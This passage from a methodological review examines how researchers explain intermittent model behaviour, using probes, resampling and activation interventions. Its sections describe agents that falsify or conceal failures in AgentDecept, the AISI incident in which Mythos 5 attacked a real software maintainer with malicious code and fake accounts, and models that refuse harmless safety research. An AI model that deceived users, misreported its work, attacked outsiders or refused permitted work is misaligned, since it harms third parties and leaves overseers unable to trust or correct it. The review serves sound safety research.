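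Once rollouts of a prompt have diverged, a probe can in principle predict success better than any measure of the prompt's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much of a probe's apparent success can still come from the prompt. In one analysis that pooled answers to different questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens beat a text-only classifier by 0.131. Among answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the text classifier 0.611, a gap of 0.044 that could be due to chance.

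A second probe in the same paper predicted which multiple-choice option an unfinished answer would end with. Among 155 answers that turned out wrong, it picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the answer actually gave only 17% of the time. The probe seems to have learned to answer the question rather than to predict how a particular answer would end. When two answers to the same question ended with different options, it matched each answer to its own option 54% of the time, which is about chance.

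Thoria and colleagues studied when errors become detectable, using next-token probabilities instead of activations. They took one response per question and measured the model's uncertainty over the first 128 tokens, the first 256 and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole response. They then trained classifiers to predict errors from each measurement. They classed a combination of model and dataset as "committed failure" if an early portion predicted errors better than the whole response did, and as "persistent uncertainty" if the whole response predicted them best.

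Fourteen of the 23 combinations fell into the first class and nine into the second. The paper's count of 20 correct predictions out of 23 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fourteen committed cases were certain to fit. The researchers classed a case as committed when an early portion did better, which is also what they predicted for those cases. Choosing the best of several early portions also makes it likely that one will do better by chance, and the average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with the awareness tests, it would be fairer to choose the portion using half of the questions and measure its advantage on the other half.

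Difficulty could also explain early detection. A hard question may make the model uncertain from its first sentence, whether or not it has committed to a mistake. The study can't separate these possibilities with one response per question. A smaller part of the study comes closer by sampling fifteen answers from each of three models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. It measured how often a model's answers agreed, which is a good indication of how hard a question is for that model. Agreement predicted errors much better than the uncertainty in a single response did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42 respectively. Adding uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, and for each model that gain could have been due to chance.

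### Robots that are about to fail

Robots pose a similar problem but allow more time to act on a warning. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In a simulator, it attempted ten household tasks from fifty starting positions each. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot had not finished after 520 steps. The model succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 attempts.

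The researchers trained classifiers to predict an attempt's outcome from the model's activations over the previous forty steps. Over all steps of the held-out attempts, the AUC was 0.80 with raw activations and 0.81 with features from a sparse autoencoder. These figures overstate how well the classifiers predict the outcome, because successful attempts end early and almost every attempt still running near the end is a failure. In the first eighty steps, the AUC was 0.68.

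The only baseline always predicted the more common outcome. But success rates varied by task, from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for placing a book in a desk caddy. The 242 failures and 258 successes make 62,436 pairs of one failure and one success. Ranking attempts only by their task's published failure rate gets 43,918 of these pairs right, counting ties as half, for an AUC of 0.70. Early in an attempt, then, the classifier's predictions may reflect little more than which task the robot is doing. The activations came from the model's first layer, averaged over the camera image, so they would reveal whether a moka pot was in view.

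Rogers and colleagues defined an early warning more carefully, since a prediction is of little use once the robot has knocked the pot out of reach. They restored saved states of the simulator and ran about four new attempts from each to find the point after which the robot almost never recovered. Before that point, the features distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for raw activations. With a moderately strict alarm, the system warned in time for 55% of failures and raised a false alarm in 25% of successes. The 0.71 comes from only 25 failures and is close to what the task alone would give, so it is hard to say how much the activations contributed.

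The same problem affects individual features. For each one, the researchers took the thirty attempts in which it was most active and counted the successes. For three of the four features most strongly linked to failure, all thirty attempts came from a single task and only one succeeded. For at least two of these three features, and probably all of them, that was the moka-pot task, in which 44 of 50 attempts failed overall. A random thirty of those fifty attempts would include at most one success about 3% of the time. That would be unusual for a feature chosen in advance, but these were among the most extreme of 2,048.

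The remaining feature, 480, is more convincing because 29 of its 30 attempts failed, and the attempts came from four tasks. In recordings of the failures, the researchers found that it became active as the arm stopped near an object and stayed active while the arm hardly moved. The feature could be a useful alarm, but it seems to detect a failure that is already under way and doesn't explain why the arm stalled in some attempts and not in others.

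## What can such comparisons show about rare deception and sporadic refusals?

A researcher can score a maths problem by checking the model's answer against the right one, but a false statement might be either deception or an honest mistake. To tell which, the researcher has to know what the model had seen or worked out before it wrote the statement. Refusals are easier to recognise, but it is just as hard to explain why a model refuses a harmless request on one attempt and grants it on the next.

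### How often agents mislead their users

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on everyday tasks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

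The benchmark has 477 tasks, each of which puts the agent under some pressure to misreport. For example, a file may be corrupted, a service may limit the number of queries, or a notice may threaten the agent's future use. Each task also has a twin without the pressure. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each run by comparing the agent's reports with a record of what it had seen and done by that point. It looks for three kinds of deception:

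- Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- Concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew, in a report that implies completeness or should have disclosed it.
- Equivocation is evasive wording about a problem that the agent had already observed.

An agent that fails is not deceptive if it admits the failure. The judge votes three times on each run, and the deception rate leaves out runs without a clear verdict.

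Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deceptive runs. In one run, it used up its query limit while clearing a mailbox, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had few deceptive runs, and Claude Opus 5 had none. Even 477 runs without a deceptive one would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The judge was one of the nine models tested, so it scored its own runs too.

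The twins are matched prompt pairs, so they can show whether pressure changes how often a model misreports on a given task, but not why two runs of the same pressured task end differently. Some pressure arrives only when the agent reaches a certain turn or uses a certain service, so an agent can finish without encountering it. If those runs were left out, the rest would no longer be comparable with their twins, because whether an agent encounters the pressure depends partly on its own actions.

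### Replaying an attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with access to the real internet. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, it instead tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. It referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

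Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary to fit the context. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary, then added up to sixteen clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the evaluation. They sampled 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all sixteen. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet. A continuation counted as an attack if Mythos 5 completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

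The clarifications changed how the model described the attack but did not stop it from attacking. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all sixteen, it still attacked in 25 of 25 continuations. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25.

Because the researchers edited the summary, these results are good evidence about what affects the attack rate from this point in the run. An explicit prohibition lowered it sharply, and information about the victim had no visible effect. But with 25 attacks out of 25, the true rate could be as low as about 89%, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

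The replays explain less about why the incident happened. Mythos 5 stayed within the rules in 34 of its 43 original runs, but the replays begin after it had prepared an attack, and from there it almost always continued. To find out why some runs broke the rules, a researcher would have to start the replays from earlier points.

The version with the prohibition comes closest to a within-prompt comparison, because all 25 continuations began with the same text but had different outcomes. Someone with access to the model's activations could compare the three attacks with the other 22 continuations. But three is a very small sample, and the simulated tools may respond differently after the first action, so the model's own sampling may not be the only reason the continuations diverge.

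Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios in which an agent working on a security challenge might attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, or one run in 300. The researchers ran each scenario five times with Mythos 5, which is enough to tell whether its 60% is closer to Model A's pattern or Model B's.

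Sorting these runs into attacks and non-attacks would group together runs in which the models gave different reasons for not attacking. When Opus 5 held back, it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A feature that distinguished Mythos 5's attacks from its other runs might therefore reflect whether it had been able to register on the simulated website.

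Comparing models raises another problem, because newer Anthropic models attacked less but were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the lower attack rates may mean that the newer models behave better or that they recognise such tests more often.

### When is a false statement deceptive?

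Mythos 5 often wrote, falsely, that the maintainer was simulated. Whether this was a lie, a mistake or something in between depends on what the model represented as true at the time.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. By this definition, a false statement counts as deception only if the model also represents the truth and intends to mislead. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough clear examples of such deception to test a detector properly.

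This is difficult partly because simple mechanisms can produce deceptive behaviour. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

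Other cases are harder to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It might have planned to hide its reasons or only acquired a habit of phrasing, and the summaries would look the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the situation, for example by changing what the model has reason to think its reader believes. If its behaviour stays the same, that suggests a habit, as it would if a dog kept whining at an owner who was plainly sceptical.

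Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked the model who was most likely to have written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, and so no more deceptive than an actor who speaks a false line on stage.

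The third difficulty is that the usual way of establishing what a model believes assumes that the belief stays the same. Researchers ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure, and call the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the instruction had changed what the model believed. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when told that it could stop role-playing.

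The AISI replays are hard to interpret for the same reason. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 separately from the continuations in which it attacked. They interpret the mismatch between its answers and its actions as a sign of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They listed fifteen invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. They found no invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, as one would expect from motivated reasoning but not from random error.

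But when the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its answer at the start may therefore not describe what it represented when it attacked, and a change of belief during the task could explain part of the mismatch. The evidence of a mismatch also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the evidence was clear for only three of them. The replays establish that Mythos 5 attacks at a high rate despite good evidence that the victim is real, but they don't establish for any single run that it represented the victim as real when it acted.

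If a model writes down a plan to mislead someone in its reasoning, its intention is fairly clear. But Smith and colleagues point out that labels based on written reasoning count deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. Like lucky guesses in a memory test, these errors put trials in the wrong group. They are also worse than random errors, because every example in the deceptive group then explicitly mentions deception, and a probe can succeed by detecting those mentions. In the AISI replays, models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

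### Probes that look for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to detect strategic deception with linear probes. One test of the probes, according to Smith and colleagues, was a scenario in which a model plays a trading bot called Alpha. The bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and if it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A denial is plainly deceptive within the story, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it counts as strategic deception, because the model may take the prompt as an instruction to play a dishonest character for a user who isn't fooled.

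The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends heavily on where its examples came from. Suppose a researcher tells a model to lie in 100 prompts and to be honest in another 100, and it always obeys. A feature that responds to the instruction to lie will separate the two groups with an AUC of 1, but it may not activate when the model lies without being told to. This is an item effect, because the separation comes from a difference between the prompts. Examples of spontaneous deception don't contain an instruction to lie, but their prompts will still differ from the honest ones unless the researcher can find a single prompt that produces both honest and deceptive responses.

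Zhang and colleagues trained three probes, one for each kind of deception in their benchmark. The examples of falsification came from real runs. Those runs contained few cases of concealment and equivocation, so the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write additional pairs of honest and deceptive dialogues from twelve templates. The written pairs have closely matched settings, but their deception is scripted.

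The falsification probe reached an AUC of 0.979 but performed much less well as an alarm. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of honest runs, it caught 56.8% of falsifications, and at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 18.9%. If 100 of 10,000 reports were falsified, the first threshold would catch about 57 of them and raise 198 false alarms, and the second would catch about 19 and raise 99. AUC averages over all pairs of honest and deceptive runs, so it can be close to 1 even if a few honest runs have some of the highest scores, and when the behaviour is rare, those few runs can cause most of the alarms.

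Zhang and colleagues also trained the probe on activations from a different model than the ones that had misled their users. They ran the finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations depend only on the text and so can't reveal anything that the original model represented but did not write. A classifier that reads the same transcripts directly would be a natural baseline. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more falsifications than any other model and Claude Opus 5 produced none, a probe that recognised Gemini's writing style would score better than chance without detecting deception.

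Because this probe reads whole transcripts, it can help find single occurrences of deception, but it doesn't explain why they occur or what determines their rate. Zhang and colleagues also cite two later benchmarks, *Liars' Bench* and its follow-up, as evidence that lie detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie. A high AUC on one collection of lies is therefore weak evidence that a detector will perform well on another.

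### Harmless requests that a model sometimes refuses

Researchers can score refusals without a theory of the model's beliefs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as coding assistants inside an imagined AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research. Only repeated samples of each task could show whether these models always refused certain tasks, like Model B, or refused every task some of the time, like Model A.

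When a model answers without reasoning first, its first few words often determine whether it refuses. Suppose that, given a harmless request, the model assigns a probability of 15% to a first token that begins a refusal and 85% to one that begins an answer. The table shows how temperature changes the refusal rate for this request and for another that the model refuses 60% of the time at temperature 1.

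| Temperature | First request refused | Second request refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 69% |
| 1 | 15% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 57% |

At temperature zero, the model appears to treat each request consistently, although it is fairly close to making the opposite decision on both. The random seed, which fixes the sequence of random draws, determines which samples are refusals but doesn't change the underlying rate. At temperature 1, the chance that the model never refuses the first request is 44% with five seeds and 4% with twenty. Angell and colleagues saw the same effect with harmful requests.

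In this example, no difference in activations explains why the model refused on one sample and answered on the next, because the samples are identical until the first token is drawn. A researcher can explain why the probability of refusing was 15% and not close to zero. If the model reasons before it replies, its samples diverge before the reply begins, and a researcher can compare samples that end in a refusal with samples that answer the same request, at some point in the reasoning. As with task errors, the comparison would need a baseline that uses only the text so far.

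The activations at the end of the prompt may help explain the 15%. In several open models, researchers have found a direction in the activations that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, and a partly distinct direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This resembles the distinction between criterion and sensitivity in signal detection theory. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because it represents the request as harmful. Or it might represent the request as harmless but be inclined to refuse almost anything, perhaps because of a strict system prompt. The activations should have a high value along the harmfulness direction if the first explanation is right, and only along the refusal direction if the second is.

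A harmfulness direction found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones may partly respond to vocabulary, which makes such measurements easy to misread. The word "kill" could raise the value even if the model has interpreted the request correctly. Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about a request or react to a simple cue. To test whether such a cue explains the 15%, a researcher could change "kill" to "stop" and sample again, but would also need to try rewordings that keep "kill".

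Refusal can be hard to tell apart from deception. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was trying to obstruct the user's goal, which someone who meant to deceive would hardly do. The model seems to have been trying to refuse within the required format. A researcher who sorted these trials only by the letter would group such refusals with lies.

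### English questions answered in Russian

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) traced this behaviour to its probable source in the training data.

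A natural language autoencoder consists of two further copies of the model. The first turns the activations at one token into a short written description, and the second, which has only the earlier layers, tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. In the paper, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true.

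In one case, a user wrote in English, mentioned vodka, and received a reply in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The mention of vodka did not seem to be the cause, because references to Russian appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

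The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, they counted how often the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply and how often they mentioned other foreign languages. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply, while mentions of the others stayed near zero. This rules out that the method simply produces mentions of foreign languages at random.

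Because the model seemed so certain on little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in its training examples. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from subtle hints and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

That discovery is the strongest part of the evidence, because it does not depend on the descriptions being accurate. But finding faulty examples doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Training a version of the model without them would test this directly. It would also help to know how often the model represents a foreign language on prompts that it answers in English. All five transcripts were failures, and a sign that appears in every failure may be just as common among successes, as Rana found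 with attention to forbidden words.

The faulty data may explain why the model switches languages at all, and the activations suggest why certain prompts are more likely to trigger a switch. Both explanations concern how often the model switches. In the vodka example, the references to Russian appeared while the model was reading the user's message, so they could not explain any difference between rollouts of that prompt.

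Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same method on a case that looked more like deception. They asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, so from its report alone, it appeared to have concealed a discrepancy it knew about.

The descriptions pointed to a less sinister explanation, that the model appeared to have worked out 491 by itself before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it wrote the misreported answer, which the researchers interpret as the model registering the mismatch without having planned to mislead anyone. A separate analysis of how features influenced the answer also found that the model had computed 491 early and gave it more weight than the tool's result.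 This is useful evidence about intent, which behavioural scores alone can't provide, but it comes from a single transcript. The early calculation happened while the model was reading the question, so it helps explain why this prompt tends to produce a misreport, but many more samples would be needed to learn whether it always does.

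## How can one tell whether a difference in activations causes the behaviour?

A feature that is more active on failures than on successes may have caused the failures or only accompanied them, or the difference may come from a mistake in the analysis. It makes sense to check for mistakes first, because that needs no new rollouts, whereas the most demanding causal tests can take millions of tokens for a single response.

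### Keeping a response's tokens together

Suppose a researcher records the activations at every token of 50 responses, half of them correct, and trains a probe to predict from the activations at any one token whether the response is correct. With 200 tokens per response, that makes 10,000 examples. Researchers commonly test a probe with five-fold cross-validation, in which they divide the examples at random into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Because the examples are individual tokens, almost every response would have tokens in both the training and test data.

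That is a serious problem because tokens from the same response have similar activations. A simple classifier given activations from one layer of a small reasoning model can identify which of 50 responses a token came from more than 90% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. A probe for correctness could use the same similarity to match each test token to its response and repeat that response's training label. If it matched 90% of tokens and guessed on the rest, it would be right about 95% of the time, even if the activations contained no general sign of correctness.

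Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all the tokens of a response in the same part, so the researcher trains the probe on forty responses and tests it on the other ten. The accuracy in this example would then fall to about 50%. The appropriate group depends on the claim. A probe that is supposed to work on new prompts needs to be tested on prompts with no rollouts in the training data, and one that is supposed to work on new tasks needs to be tested on tasks with none.

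The number of responses also determines the effective sample size. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 independent examples, but about 7 percentage points with 50 responses.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. Suppose a feature has values of 9, 8 and 6 in three failed rollouts of a prompt, and 7, 4 and 2 in three successful ones. The means differ by 3.3. There are 20 ways to label three of the six rollouts as failures, and only two give a difference at least this large: the real labelling and the one that picks 9, 8 and 7. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%. With larger samples there are too many labellings to list, so researchers draw a thousand or so at random.

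The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. For a within-prompt comparison, the researcher shuffles outcomes only among rollouts of the same prompt. For a probe that reads single tokens, all the tokens in a response should still share one label after the shuffle. In the example with 50 responses, the faulty probe would still score about 95% after such a shuffle, which would expose the leak. If the researcher instead gave each token its own random label, accuracy would drop to 50% and the original result would look real.

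Each shuffle should also go through the whole analysis, including any choice of the best layer or feature, to show how high the best one scores by chance.

A permutation test rules out chance and many analysis errors, but not item effects. For example, the feature for "urgent" would easily pass a test that shuffled outcomes across prompts.

### The same probe on an untrained model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe similar false discoveries in language models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced all the trained weights of BERT, an early Google model, with random numbers, then gave it 300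 film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but it still turns different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn to detect words such as "awful" in those activations and use them to predict sentiment.

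This suggests a control, which is to train the same probe on many copies of the model with random weights:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with 20 randomised copies. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third test used a different model, whose copies kept the trained word representations but had randomised later layers. The trained model's final layers contained significantly more information about where places are in the world than the randomised ones did.

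With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the trained model had to score higher than every copy to reach the usual 5% threshold. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its scores did rise relative to the random copies in later layers. More copies would make the test more sensitive.

To apply this control to intermittent behaviour, a researcher would run the saved rollouts through the random copies and keep the original outcome labels. If a probe predicts failure equally well from the copies' activations, it is probably relying on the text. Méloux and colleagues consider the control a very weak test, and a difference that passes it may still have no influence on the behaviour.

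In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between information a system contains and information it uses. For example, researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. A researcher has to change the information in a model to find out whether the model uses it.

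### Changing the activations

Ablation removes a component or feature. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here v is often the average difference in activations between failures and successes, and α sets the strength. If v helps to cause failures, adding it to successful runs should produce more failures, and subtracting it should produce fewer.

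Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose one version of the car-wash question leads to "walk" and a slightly edited version leads to "drive". The researcher runs the first version again but replaces one component's activations with those from the second:

effect = F(failed run with the component replaced) − F(failed run)

F measures the outcome, for example the score z for "drive" minus the score for "walk". If F is −2 in the failed run, 3 in the successful run and 1 after patching, the effect is 3, which is 60% of the gap between the runs. If these were the only two possible tokens, the chance of "drive" at temperature 1 would rise from 12% to 73%. Patching from the failed run into the successful one tests whether the component can also produce the failure.

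Patching between two rollouts of one prompt is harder. Their activations are identical until their text differs, so copying activations from before that point changes nothing. After that point, the copied activations also carry information about the different words, and the tokens may no longer line up. A researcher can still test a specific feature by setting it to its level in successful rollouts, sampling a few hundred new continuations, and comparing their failure rate with that of unaltered continuations. Changing a random direction by the same amount provides a control, because any large disturbance might affect the outcome.

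These experiments can show that a component influences the behaviour, but the size of the influence is less certain. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of second prompt can change the result of a patching experiment, and that measuring the outcome by scores instead of probabilities can change which components seem most important. It also describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that weren't comparable.

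### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose each of a model's normal activations for some category consists of two numbers and lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal. But if a researcher combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

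Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including patching with average differences and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Some are harmless because the change doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. This risk should be greater when researchers amplify a component beyond its usual level, as Yang and colleagues did to repair failed prompts.

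In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were designed to stay inactive on every test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. One task was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Because they could switch the planted pathways off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only because a planted pathway became active.

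On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far altered activations lie from normal ones did worse than chance at detecting interventions that worked through a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. These interventions tended to stay closer to normal activations than genuine interventions did. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricted each neuron in the later layers to its normal range and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This test gave AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

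The method of intervention also mattered. Liu and Chen trained a direction to produce the desired answer in the pronoun task. When the planted pathways were of the kinds that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of the direction's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified models, ordinary patching almost never depended on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring about patching, but a check for out-of-range activity would have missed nearly all cases in which only the combination of activity was abnormal. A researcher who searches for a direction that repairs failures has more reason for caution, because the search may find a pathway that the model never uses by itself.

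### Backup components and misleading repairs

If two components can each produce a behaviour, removing either one may change nothing, and a researcher who ablated them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later parts of a language model can partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. They also describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its preparatory activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area on both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. A fairer test of the "keys" features in GPT-2 small would therefore remove them all at once.

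Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing disturbs other regions that the song depends on.

Even a successful repair may not identify the original cause, as with the attention heads that Yang and colleagues strengthened. Suppose a model outputs "walk" because it fails to use the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. Steering it along a direction that makes the word "drive" more likely would correct the answer, but the model would still fail to use that fact.

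Hu and colleagues distinguish whether a component affects a behaviour (its causal relevance) from the operation it performs (its causal role). They recommend that researchers state the supposed role in advance and predict where and when an intervention's effects should appear and what should stay the same. For instance, if a component represents where the car is, changing it should alter the model's answer to "Where is my car?" as well as its recommendation. Changing a component that only favours the word "drive" should not alter the answer to that question.

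This is good advice, though the paper argues from past examples and doesn't test whether following it leads to more reliable conclusions. Méloux and colleagues are less optimistic that more experiments will identify a single explanation, because when a network contains several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, different explanations can fit the same results equally well. They suggest that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer and report how uncertain the answers are.

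### Resampling from successive points in a response

A researcher can stop a response partway through and let the model continue from there many times, instead of altering activations. Every continuation is then text the model could have produced anyway.

The simplest version is to rerun the entire response. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments (2026)* did this with maths problems to study harmful overthinking, in which further reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. On problems where the original response had failed in this way, 23.8% of new responses did too, compared with 2.1% on problems where the original had stayed correct. Some problems are therefore much more prone to this failure than others, but about three quarters of reruns avoided it even where the original response had not.

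The researcher can find where a particular response went wrong by resampling from the end of each sentence. Suppose 5 of 100 continuations fail when they start just before a certain sentence, and 60 of 100 fail when they start just after it. The difference of 55 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, so the sentence almost certainly raised the risk of failure, given the text before it.

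How much the sentence explains depends on how often the model writes it. The 5% is an average over everything the model might write next:

0.05 = 0.60 × s + r × (1 − s)

Here s is the probability of the sentence and r is the failure rate averaged over the alternative sentences. Because r cannot be negative, s can be at most 0.05/0.60, or about 8%. If s is 5%, r is about 2%, and the sentence appears in 0.03/0.05, or 60%, of the failures from this point. If s is 1%, the sentence appears in only 12% of them.

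The largest jump in failure rate found by searching a long response can be due to chance. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 20% throughout a response of 100 sentences. With ten continuations per sentence, the largest apparent jump would typically be around 45 percentage points, compared with about 14 with a hundred continuations. New continuations from the points before and after a jump would show whether it is real, for the same reason that Shanks recommended selecting with one measurement and estimating with another.

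### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this method at every token. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about thirty questions from each of seven tasks and generated each original response with greedy decoding. At each position, they sampled 30 continuations from every token with a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities and used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers. This took about a million tokens per response.

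One question required the name of an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara". After that, almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other turning points were less obvious. In one maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

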